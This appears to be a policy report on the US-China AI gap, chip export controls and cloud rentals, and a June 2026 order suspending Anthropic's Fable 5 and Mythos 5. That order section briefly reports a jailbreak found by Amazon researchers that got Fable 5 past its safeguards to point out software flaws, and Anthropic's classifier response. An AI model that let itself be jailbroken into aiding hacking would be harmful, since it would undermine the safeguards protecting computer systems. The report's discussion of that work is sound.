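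However, K3 took nearly an hour per task on that test and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. On the Intelligence Index, it had cost about half as much per task as Opus 4.8 ($0.94 against $1.80), according to Artificial Analysis (2026). K3.1 Pro costs $2.11 per task on the current version of the index. Its price per token is half that of Opus 5.5, but it used 150 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with 87 million for the median model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Rankings by score alone leave out time and cost, so a customer with a fixed budget could find the Chinese lag shorter or longer than the rankings suggest, depending on the job.

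Unreleased models are the hardest factor to account for. Public rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and developers in both countries have stronger ones in progress. If American companies hold theirs back longer, for safety checks or to use them internally first, the true gap is larger than the published one. AISI partly addresses this by testing restricted models such as Mythos 5, but it can test only what companies give it.

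### Two companies ahead of everyone else

A national lag compares only the best model from each country. The table gives each company's best score on the Epoch index as of 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Country | Best model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 |
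| Google | United States | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 157.1 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 156.2 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August | 155.2 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 155.2 |
| Zhipu | China | GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 |
| MiniMax | China | M3 | 1 June | 147.8 |

The six companies below the top two alternate between China and the United States, and their scores span only about two points, which is less than the uncertainty in any one of them. At the end of the summer, then, saying that everyone else trailed Anthropic and OpenAI would have been about as accurate as saying that China trailed America. The sudo L7 results have the same pattern, with Meta's Muse Wonder and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scoring 16.1%, slightly below the two Chinese models. Google has released the Gemini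 4 series since Epoch's table ends, so it may well have moved ahead of that group on the index.

The top two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are very close. OpenAI reached 161.7 on 23 April, and Anthropic passed that score with Fable 5 less than seven weeks later, on 9 June. In November they were about level again. Chinese companies are just as close to one another. Seventeen days after K3's release, Alibaba came within a point of its score.

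### How long could American companies pause?

Anthropic's six-week delay hurts it mainly against OpenAI, and the Epoch scores allow a rough estimate of how far such a pause could set a company back. Suppose one of the two companies had stopped improving its models on 9 November 2026, when both were about to be level at 174, while the other kept gaining 14 points a year. After six weeks, the company that paused would have been 1.6 points behind. The American lead over China would not have changed, because the other company would still have held it.

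If a law made every American company pause on the same day, none would lose its place to another, but the national lead would shrink by a month for each month of the pause. The lead would last until a Chinese model reached 174.

One estimate assumes that Chinese companies remain as far behind as K3 was in July, which would have them reach 174 in late March 2027, 4.4 months after Fable 5.2. The other assumes that the best Chinese score rises by 14 points a year from K3's 157.3. It would then reach 174 in late September 2027, 10.5 months after Fable 5.2. Even that may be too fast, because China's best score rose by about 12 points a year between DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, and K3. At that rate, it would reach 174 about 13 months after Fable 5.2.

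| Length of pause | One company alone: points behind its American rival | All American companies: lead over China left, short estimate | All American companies: lead over China left, long estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.5 | 3.9 months | 10.0 months |
| 6 weeks | 1.6 | 3.0 months | 9.1 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 1.4 months | 7.5 months |
| 6 months | 7.0 | none | 4.5 months |

The index can't reliably detect a deficit of 1.6 points, so a company could pause alone for six weeks without its models becoming noticeably worse than its rival's. The commercial cost could still be serious, because improvements arrive with each new model and the rival might release its next one during the pause.

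The calculations also assume that a pause stops all progress, including research and work on unreleased models, and that Chinese companies keep improving at the same speed. Both assumptions probably make the lead look shorter than it would be. A real law probably wouldn't stop everything, and if American companies kept improving at half speed, the lead would last about twice as long on the long estimate. Chinese companies might also slow down if they had no newer American models to learn from. But they could also improve faster than their trend. Fable 5.2 beat the American trend by about six points, and a Chinese model that beat the Chinese trend by as much would cut five months off the long estimate.

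## How do US chip controls sort buyers by country?

US law sorts buyers of advanced AI chips mainly by where they or their parent companies are headquartered. Until November 2026, this test applied to companies that bought chips but not to those that rented them, and Chinese developers rented many chips in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, aimed to end this with a rule that took effect on 19 November.

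### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), they covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. The controls could also apply to chips made abroad. *United States Announces Export Controls* explains that all high-end chips had some connection to the United States, and that China had no domestic equivalent.

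The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials had put too much weight on data exchange and underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

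In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and relied mainly on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H200 chip performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 2023 extension also added the parent-company test, under which a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China needs a licence for these chips wherever in the world it wants to install them.

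The Biden administration went much further in its last week, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted the world into three tiers. According to *BIS Export Controls* (2026), a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, close allies in the top tier needed no licence, buyers in the middle tier could expect approval, and buyers in the bottom tier, which included China, could expect refusal.

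The diffusion rule also created the first control on AI models themselves. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for close allies. Models with published weights were exempt at any size. The training run assumed earlier for MiniMax's M4 used 4 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold.

Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed it in November 2026, along with the entry for model weights. The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models was a separate measure.

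The US has tightened and then loosened its limits on which chips China itself may buy. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for exports of the H20 too, and Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of inventory. The government relented a few months later. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips of the H200's class from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. An H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of an H20.

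Under the January rule, the US government now has a procedure for allowing sales to China of chips it once blocked entirely. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, which leaves out Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. According to the Federal Register, a seller may ship to China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to US customers. The Chinese buyer must also screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

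### Why a Chinese company could rent what it could not buy

For many years, BIS did not count renting out computing power as an export, so export controls did not apply to it. BIS took this view in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer sends in data and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is. A company in Shanghai could therefore rent a chip in Malaysia that an American company would have needed a licence to ship to it.

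Many in Congress called this the "cloud loophole". In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

The November rule restricts these rentals indirectly, without a new law. It still doesn't count the rental itself as an export, but it requires a licence to ship chips to a data centre that will rent out a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write the rule. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that the pressure for the rule came from outside BIS, which normally handles such questions.

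### Two new licences and one exclusion

The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), creates two separate licence requirements.

The data-centre licence depends on who uses the chips. A supplier needs the licence if it knows that a data centre, in any country, will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in "Country Group D:5". That group consists of the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. Under the rule, sellers and data centres are expected to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

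The threshold comes to about 758 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). That is a lot of computing power for most businesses but not for a leading AI developer. At 40% of their peak speed, that many H200s would take about two years to train a model using 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model would be badly out of date by then.

The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips to serve local banks, its operator needs a licence to lease them later to a Chinese developer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that several data centres count as one if their operator has networked them to work as a unit. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for shops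 and social media are exempt.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers chips sent there unusually likely to be passed on to others. This requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Exporters using this exemption must file reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

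The exclusion for American companies covers only the five-country licence. The table shows how the requirements combine for a shipment of new H200s, assuming that any Chinese tenant uses more than 12 million TPP.

| Who receives the chips | Where | Who uses them | Licence before 19 November 2026? | Licence now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | China | Itself | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore company with a Chinese parent | Malaysia | Itself | Yes | Yes |
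| Malaysian operator | Malaysia | Chinese tenant | No | Yes, on two grounds |
| Malaysian operator | Malaysia | Malaysian tenant | No | Yes |
| American operator | Malaysia | Malaysian tenant | No | No, but reports |
| American operator | Malaysia | Chinese tenant | No | Yes |
| German operator | Germany | Chinese tenant | No | Yes |

US chip controls now apply different rules to Malaysian and American operators in the same town, even if they serve the same Malaysian customers. This gives American cloud companies an advantage in Southeast Asia, whether or not the drafters intended it.

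### A Chinese-owned company in Singapore

Sentosa Labs, a hypothetical company, is registered in Singapore and all its staff work there, but a company in Hangzhou owns it. It wants to train a model on 2,000 H200s in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The chips total 31.7 million TPP.

Even before November, Sentosa would have needed a licence to buy the chips. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that the parent-company test predated the diffusion rule and still applied. But Sentosa could have rented the chips from a Malaysian operator without either side needing a licence.

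If the operator orders new chips for Sentosa today, its supplier needs a licence both because the chips are going to Malaysia and because of who will use them. If the chips are already in Johor, the operator needs a licence before it lets Sentosa start using them. If Sentosa was already a tenant, the operator has until 17 February. BIS will judge each application on its merits.

Sentosa could cut its order to 700 chips, or 11.1 million TPP, which would avoid the data-centre licence but leave it with too few chips to train a competitive model. Moving to Germany would remove only the five-country licence. Sentosa could also rent 667 chips at each of three unconnected data centres. This would work poorly for training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connecting the sites would bring them back under the rule. It might work quite well for answering customers' questions, since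 each site can run its own copy of a finished model. The threshold therefore restricts training more than daily use, although BIS mentions both as reasons for the rule.

By contrast, Halcyon, the invented company with a Singapore headquarters, American shareholders and Chinese researchers, has no Chinese parent. A data centre could therefore rent it any number of chips without needing the data-centre licence. The researchers' citizenship doesn't matter for this purpose.

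### The Megaspeed records

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore, is the best-documented case of the practice the rule addresses. Reuters reviewed its internal records and found US$13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware covered by US export restrictions on China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The $16.7b in the title is in Singapore dollars.

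Many of the records involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's unit in Singapore. They include billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for Blackwell-based systems and computing capacity through 2028, according to *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026). The US$13 billion total covers 2024 and 2025 and combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it doesn't measure the value of chips delivered. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets.

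Megaspeed is suspected of two different things. One is giving Chinese companies remote use of chips that stayed in Southeast Asia, which BIS had treated as lawful for years. The other is passing chips on to China, which would have been illegal under the old rules too. Malaysia's trade ministry and customs are checking whether SpeedMatrix, a local Megaspeed unit, re-exported any of the chips it brought in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Investigators can't settle that from the contracts alone, because they also have to find out where the chips are.

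The deposits make even lawful arrangements hard to classify by country. A Chinese company that provides the money for chips, reserves them for years and does most of the computing on them has nearly everything an owner has except the title. A test based on the buyer's headquarters would still treat the chips as Singaporean. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, so operators may face disputes about past deals as well as new paperwork.

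The Wall Street Journal reported that Malaysian data centres had become an important source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to Parekh's summary in *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (2026). Parekh argues that this arrangement was mostly the US government's choice. That seems fair for rentals, given the 2009 and 2014 opinions, but it does not justify smuggling.

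Within days of the new rule, some sellers told smaller cloud companies that they would supply no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report described in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). That is stricter than the law, which allows up to 12 million TPP without a data-centre licence. A seller could lose much more by misjudging a small Chinese tenant than by turning it away, so in practice sellers may sort buyers by country much more strictly than the rule requires.

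Governments in the region have less freedom to choose. Under the US rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that Singapore says it does not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws. *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has warned of countermeasures.

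### Have the controls slowed China down?

Supporters of the controls argue that whoever has more computing power can build better models, and that the United States has kept its lead partly by limiting China's share. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* takes this view and calls the controls critical to preserving America's advantage. Chinese developers have at times said that chips are their main difficulty. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

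Megaspeed's records also support the claim of a shortage. Alibaba had access to Chinese-made chips and plenty of skilled engineers, yet its unit paid billions in deposits for Nvidia systems abroad. It is unlikely to have done so if it could have met its needs as cheaply at home.

A shortage need not produce a long lag, however. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, and that everyone learns the methods at once. A developer with 1/*k* of the leader's computing power would then reach the leader's level after

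lag in years = ln *k* ÷ ln 3

A competitor with half the leader's computing power lags by about seven and a half months, one with a third by a year, and one with a tenth by just over two years. These figures assume a particular rate of improvement, but at any steady rate, limits on chips delay a competitor rather than stop it.

On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, though Kimi K3 trailed by only four. In this simple model, a seven-month lag corresponds to slightly more than half the leader's computing power. If Chinese companies have about that much, some of it has got past the controls. If they have much less, they must be making up the difference some other way, perhaps with better methods or by learning from American models.

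US chip controls have certainly leaked to some extent. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be around a million chips. The estimate suggests that enforcement has been poor, but also that Chinese AI has relied heavily on the chips the controls cover, so tighter enforcement might have a real effect.

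The American lead alone is weak evidence of whether the controls work, because American companies also spend far more and were already ahead before the controls began in October 2022. The lead did not grow over four years of controls, but it might have disappeared without them, and nobody can observe what would have happened.

Critics argue that the controls gave China reasons to build what it would otherwise have bought. CSIS notes that in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, much more advanced than the 14- to 16-nanometre limit the controls were meant to enforce. MiniMax now serves M4 on Huawei chips. But Chinese five-year plans had made technological self-reliance a national priority before 2022, so the controls can at most have sped up that push. They did guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have gone to Nvidia.

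### Did they push China towards open models?

The critics also say the controls led China to turn to efficient, open-weight models. Developers short of chips have reason to use fewer of them, and users who fear losing access to foreign services have reason to prefer models they can download. Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this in programmers' behaviour.

Jin and colleagues used records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. To work on someone else's project there, a programmer usually begins by copying, or "forking", it into their own account. Jin and colleagues counted forks in the five weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and a further tightening in December 2024. They compared forks of projects related to language models with forks of other projects, and compared activity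 they associated with China to activity they associated with the United States.

After the policy events, the average language-model project gained 0.143 extra forks a week from the Chinese group and 0.012 from the American one. The difference was largest around the events that restricted access to advanced chips. Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers published relatively more after 2022 on ways to save computing power, such as compressing models.

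The weakest part of the method is how it assigns forks to countries. Jin and colleagues did not know where the programmers were, so they counted forks made through the 17:00 hour as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use Universal Time. If the study does too, its "Chinese" group includes forks made during the whole working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. That group also covers 18 hours of the day and the American one only six, so an equal rise in every hour would make the Chinese increase three times as large. The actual ratio is about twelve, so the longer window doesn't explain the result by itself, but programmers in other countries might explain some of the rest.

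Other events fell within the same weeks. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out 13 days after the CHIPS Act became law, and DeepSeek released its V3 model 24 days after the December 2024 tightening of chip controls. Both attracted many programmers for reasons unrelated to American policy. Comparing the two groups removes any surge that was equally large in both, but the DeepSeek release may well have excited programmers in China more than those in America.

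The evidence from research papers has a similar problem. Jin and colleagues compared the number of papers on efficiency rather than their share of each country's output. Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall, so the Chinese count could have pulled ahead even if researchers' interests had stayed the same.

Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Even if the controls did cause the extra forks, that would explain why programmers copied more code, including American code, but not why Alibaba or DeepSeek published their weights. Those companies already had a commercial reason to publish, which was to win users, and Chinese policy had encouraged open collaboration since 2015. The controls probably strengthened these motives, but the study can't separate the effect of the controls from that of the other influences.

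The February deadline may provide better evidence. If BIS refuses most licences and the loss of computing power matters as much as supporters of the controls believe, developers that relied on rented Nvidia chips abroad should fall behind those that had already moved to Chinese chips. If both groups keep pace with the American leaders, critics will have a stronger case.

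## Who may use American models?

American AI companies normally decide who may use their hosted models, based mostly on where customers are located and who owns those customers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed a restriction based on citizenship instead, ordering Anthropic to keep its two newest models from every foreign national. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone.

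### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, especially against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations it trusted to use it for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 that Friday evening, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers within hours and published its objections the same night in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. In *US blocks foreign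 access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, Chow (2026) describes the order as the first export control on specific AI models.

The government acted because of a jailbreak, a method of getting a model to do things that its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon had found one for Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

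Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. It said it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, which led Fable 5 to point out some minor software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the order did not keep this ability from Chinese hackers, who could already get it from a Chinese company. Anthropic also argued that no developer could release a new model if the government held everyone to this standard, because nobody knows how to build safeguards that never fail.

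Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong incentive to find the jailbreak harmless. It had also warned that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards, so officials had some reason for alarm when they heard that someone had bypassed them.

The order is harder to defend than the worry behind it. It applied only to foreigners, but a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration and could not see why the administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China but bar the British from the best American models.

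Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, so hostility to Anthropic probably doesn't fully explain the order.

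### How the dispute ended

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again and allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption covered the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed off for several more days, which makes sense only if the government trusted vetted users more than safeguards.

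Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that it stops the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company also made four commitments to the government. It will give officials early access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, so that they can test both before release. It will also tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

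Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic's proposal scores four things: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would score very low on the first measure, going by Anthropic's account of the report. A common scale might have shortened the June dispute, although the two sides would still have had to agree on the facts.

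In a public statement reproduced by the trade news site GovConWire, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is a strong word here, because an executive order of 2 June had created only a voluntary arrangement between developers and the government, and Anthropic's new commitments are also voluntary. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair procedure. Meanwhile, as Bove observes, the government might intervene again whenever it sees fit, and investors in the company have to take that into account.

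### Is answering a question an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that certain transactions now need a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the letter in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule against supplying the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That rule is an odd basis for keeping civilians in Canada from using a chatbot, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for applying these grounds to every foreign person in the world.

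Inside the United States, the order relied on the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. U.S. permanent residents don't count as foreign, so the ban covered a British engineer on a work visa but not a Chinese engineer with a green card.

It is hard to say what Anthropic "releases" when it lets someone use a model. Rozenshtein considers three possible targets for a control: the weights, the model's answers, and any use of the model.

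Export law fits model weights best, because anyone who has the weights has the technology itself. But Anthropic never sends customers Fable 5's weights. A control on weights alone would have affected only foreign employees who work with the weights, and Anthropic may have needed some of them to repair the safeguards.

A model's answers do reach its users. The rules define technology to include information "necessary" to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that explained how to build a cyberweapon might well qualify as technology. But the letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and did not specify which controlled items the models would help someone make or use.

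The remaining argument is that using the model is itself an export, which the government's own earlier statements contradict. BIS had for years taken the view that neither using software on someone else's servers nor renting computing power is an export. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that a person who asks Fable 5 a question gets text back and never sees the weights or the design.

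The government's best reply is probably that rivals can use distillation, which means training their own models on another model's answers. If enough answers let a competitor copy much of what a model can do, then access does give the technology away, though slowly. Anthropic's complaint that Chinese developers do this to its models helps the government's case. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. With a lot of work, someone can reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only source code. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

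Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, makes the broader case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist to govern things like frontier models, which have both civilian and military uses. That is a good argument for controlling frontier models, but a weaker one for the claim that Congress has already authorised this order. The House of Representatives would have had little reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act if BIS could already regulate remote use.

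Commerce has not been consistent either. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic counted the use of a model as an export, but Commerce's November rule on rented chips still does not count the rental itself as one. Under these positions, a Chinese company can train a model on rented American chips in Malaysia without receiving an export of computing power, while a British tourist who used Fable 5 in New York in June would have received an export.

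Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never need to rule on them. Without a ruling, the next developer to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty about whether it is lawful.

### Why companies can't easily check nationality

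Export officials usually enforce their rules by tracking serial numbers, inspecting storage sites and visiting buyers to check that an item is where it should be. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that none of these methods works for a hosted model. To open an account, a user typically fills in a form that asks for an email address but not a nationality. The provider can also see roughly where a connection comes from, but location is a poor guide to citizenship, since millions of foreigners live in the United States and millions of Americans live abroad.

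Anthropic could in principle have asked every user for a passport. Suppose that it had 100 million users, that 80 million of them were foreign nationals, and that its check wrongly accepted only one foreigner in a thousand. It would still have let in

80,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 80,000 people,

and each of them could have been an unlicensed export. A company in that position will probably shut down the service first and build the check later, if at all, particularly when the order takes effect on a Friday evening.

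This is even harder with business customers. A hospital or bank with thousands of employees may appear to Anthropic as one account, and some of those employees use Claude through internal tools without knowing which model is answering. Another law firm's analysis, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned customers that they might have to control access by foreign staff themselves. Some customers had set their software to switch automatically to the newest model, so they could have come under the order without making any decision.

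Just Security, an online law journal, attributes the difficulty to how lawmakers designed export law, which was for single transfers of fixed information between parties who know each other. A hosted model produces new text on demand for customers its owner has mostly never met. Earlier officials knew that rules about persons cause trouble even in ordinary workplaces. Chris McGuire, a former official, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on business in the United States.

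### Which countries do the companies serve?

The companies' own limits mostly avoid this problem because they depend on location, which is easier to check than citizenship. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of the places where customers may use their models. The table compares some entries as they stood between April and June 2026.

| Place | OpenAI (API) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini API) |
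|---|---|---|---|
| China | No | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No |
| Iran | No | No | No |
| North Korea | No | No | No |
| Belarus | No | No | No |
| Cuba | No | No | No |
| Afghanistan | Yes | No | No |
| Central African Republic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Yes | No | Yes |

All three companies exclude China and America's other main adversaries, and they serve most of the rest of the world. They differ on smaller markets. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* includes Myanmar but not Venezuela, and Google does the reverse. Google's list also includes Antarctica and the Pitcairn Islands. Neither company offers its API in Hong Kong. People in places missing from Google's list may still be able to use Gemini, since Google tells them to try it through Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses.

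A place can be missing from OpenAI's list of supported countries and territories for many reasons. American sanctions are an obvious reason for Iran and Cuba, but no general US law forbade American companies to offer chatbots in China. OpenAI lists only the places it supports, so customers elsewhere can see that their country is missing but not why. In July 2024, OpenAI began to block connections to its API from China. China was already missing from the list, so OpenAI was enforcing an existing rule more strictly.

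Access depends on a user's location rather than citizenship, so a Chinese student in Paris may use ChatGPT but a French engineer in Shanghai may not. Travellers can lose access to accounts they have paid for. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, some people still see error messages after they return home.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025 Anthropic began restricting customers by ownership as well as location. It had found that companies from China and other unsupported regions were still using Claude, for instance through their subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore bans any organisation controlled from such a region through its ownership, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies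 headquartered in those regions. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) describes this as the first such restriction by an American AI company.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. First, Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where its staff work or what they prefer. Second, such companies could use Claude to improve their own models, through distillation for example, and then compete with trusted American and allied companies. Anthropic's stated concern about competition makes the second reason commercial as well as strategic. The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by The Decoder, a technology news site.

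Indirect ownership can be awkward to calculate. Suppose a company in Hangzhou owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a start-up in Berlin. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Hangzhou company 36% of the start-up, well under half, but it can outvote the other shareholders at each step. Anthropic's rule is mainly about control, with majority ownership as one example, so the start-up would probably be barred. It would probably not be barred because of an investor with 45% and no control.

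The ownership rule resembles the parent-company test for chips and leads to the same results for the two invented companies. Sentosa Labs, which is in Singapore and has a Chinese parent, may not use Claude. Halcyon, which has a Singapore headquarters, American shareholders and Chinese researchers, may use it. The June order would have excluded both companies. The next table compares how that order and Anthropic's own rules apply to several people who might want to use Fable 5.

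| User | Anthropic's own rules | Order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in Ohio with US permanent residence | Allowed | Allowed |
| Chinese citizen in Ohio on a student visa | Allowed | Barred |
| British nurse in Leeds | Allowed | Barred |
| French engineer in Shanghai | Barred | Barred |
| Staff of Sentosa Labs in Singapore | Barred | Barred |
| American employee of a Chinese-owned company incorporated in Ohio, on its account | Barred | Allowed |

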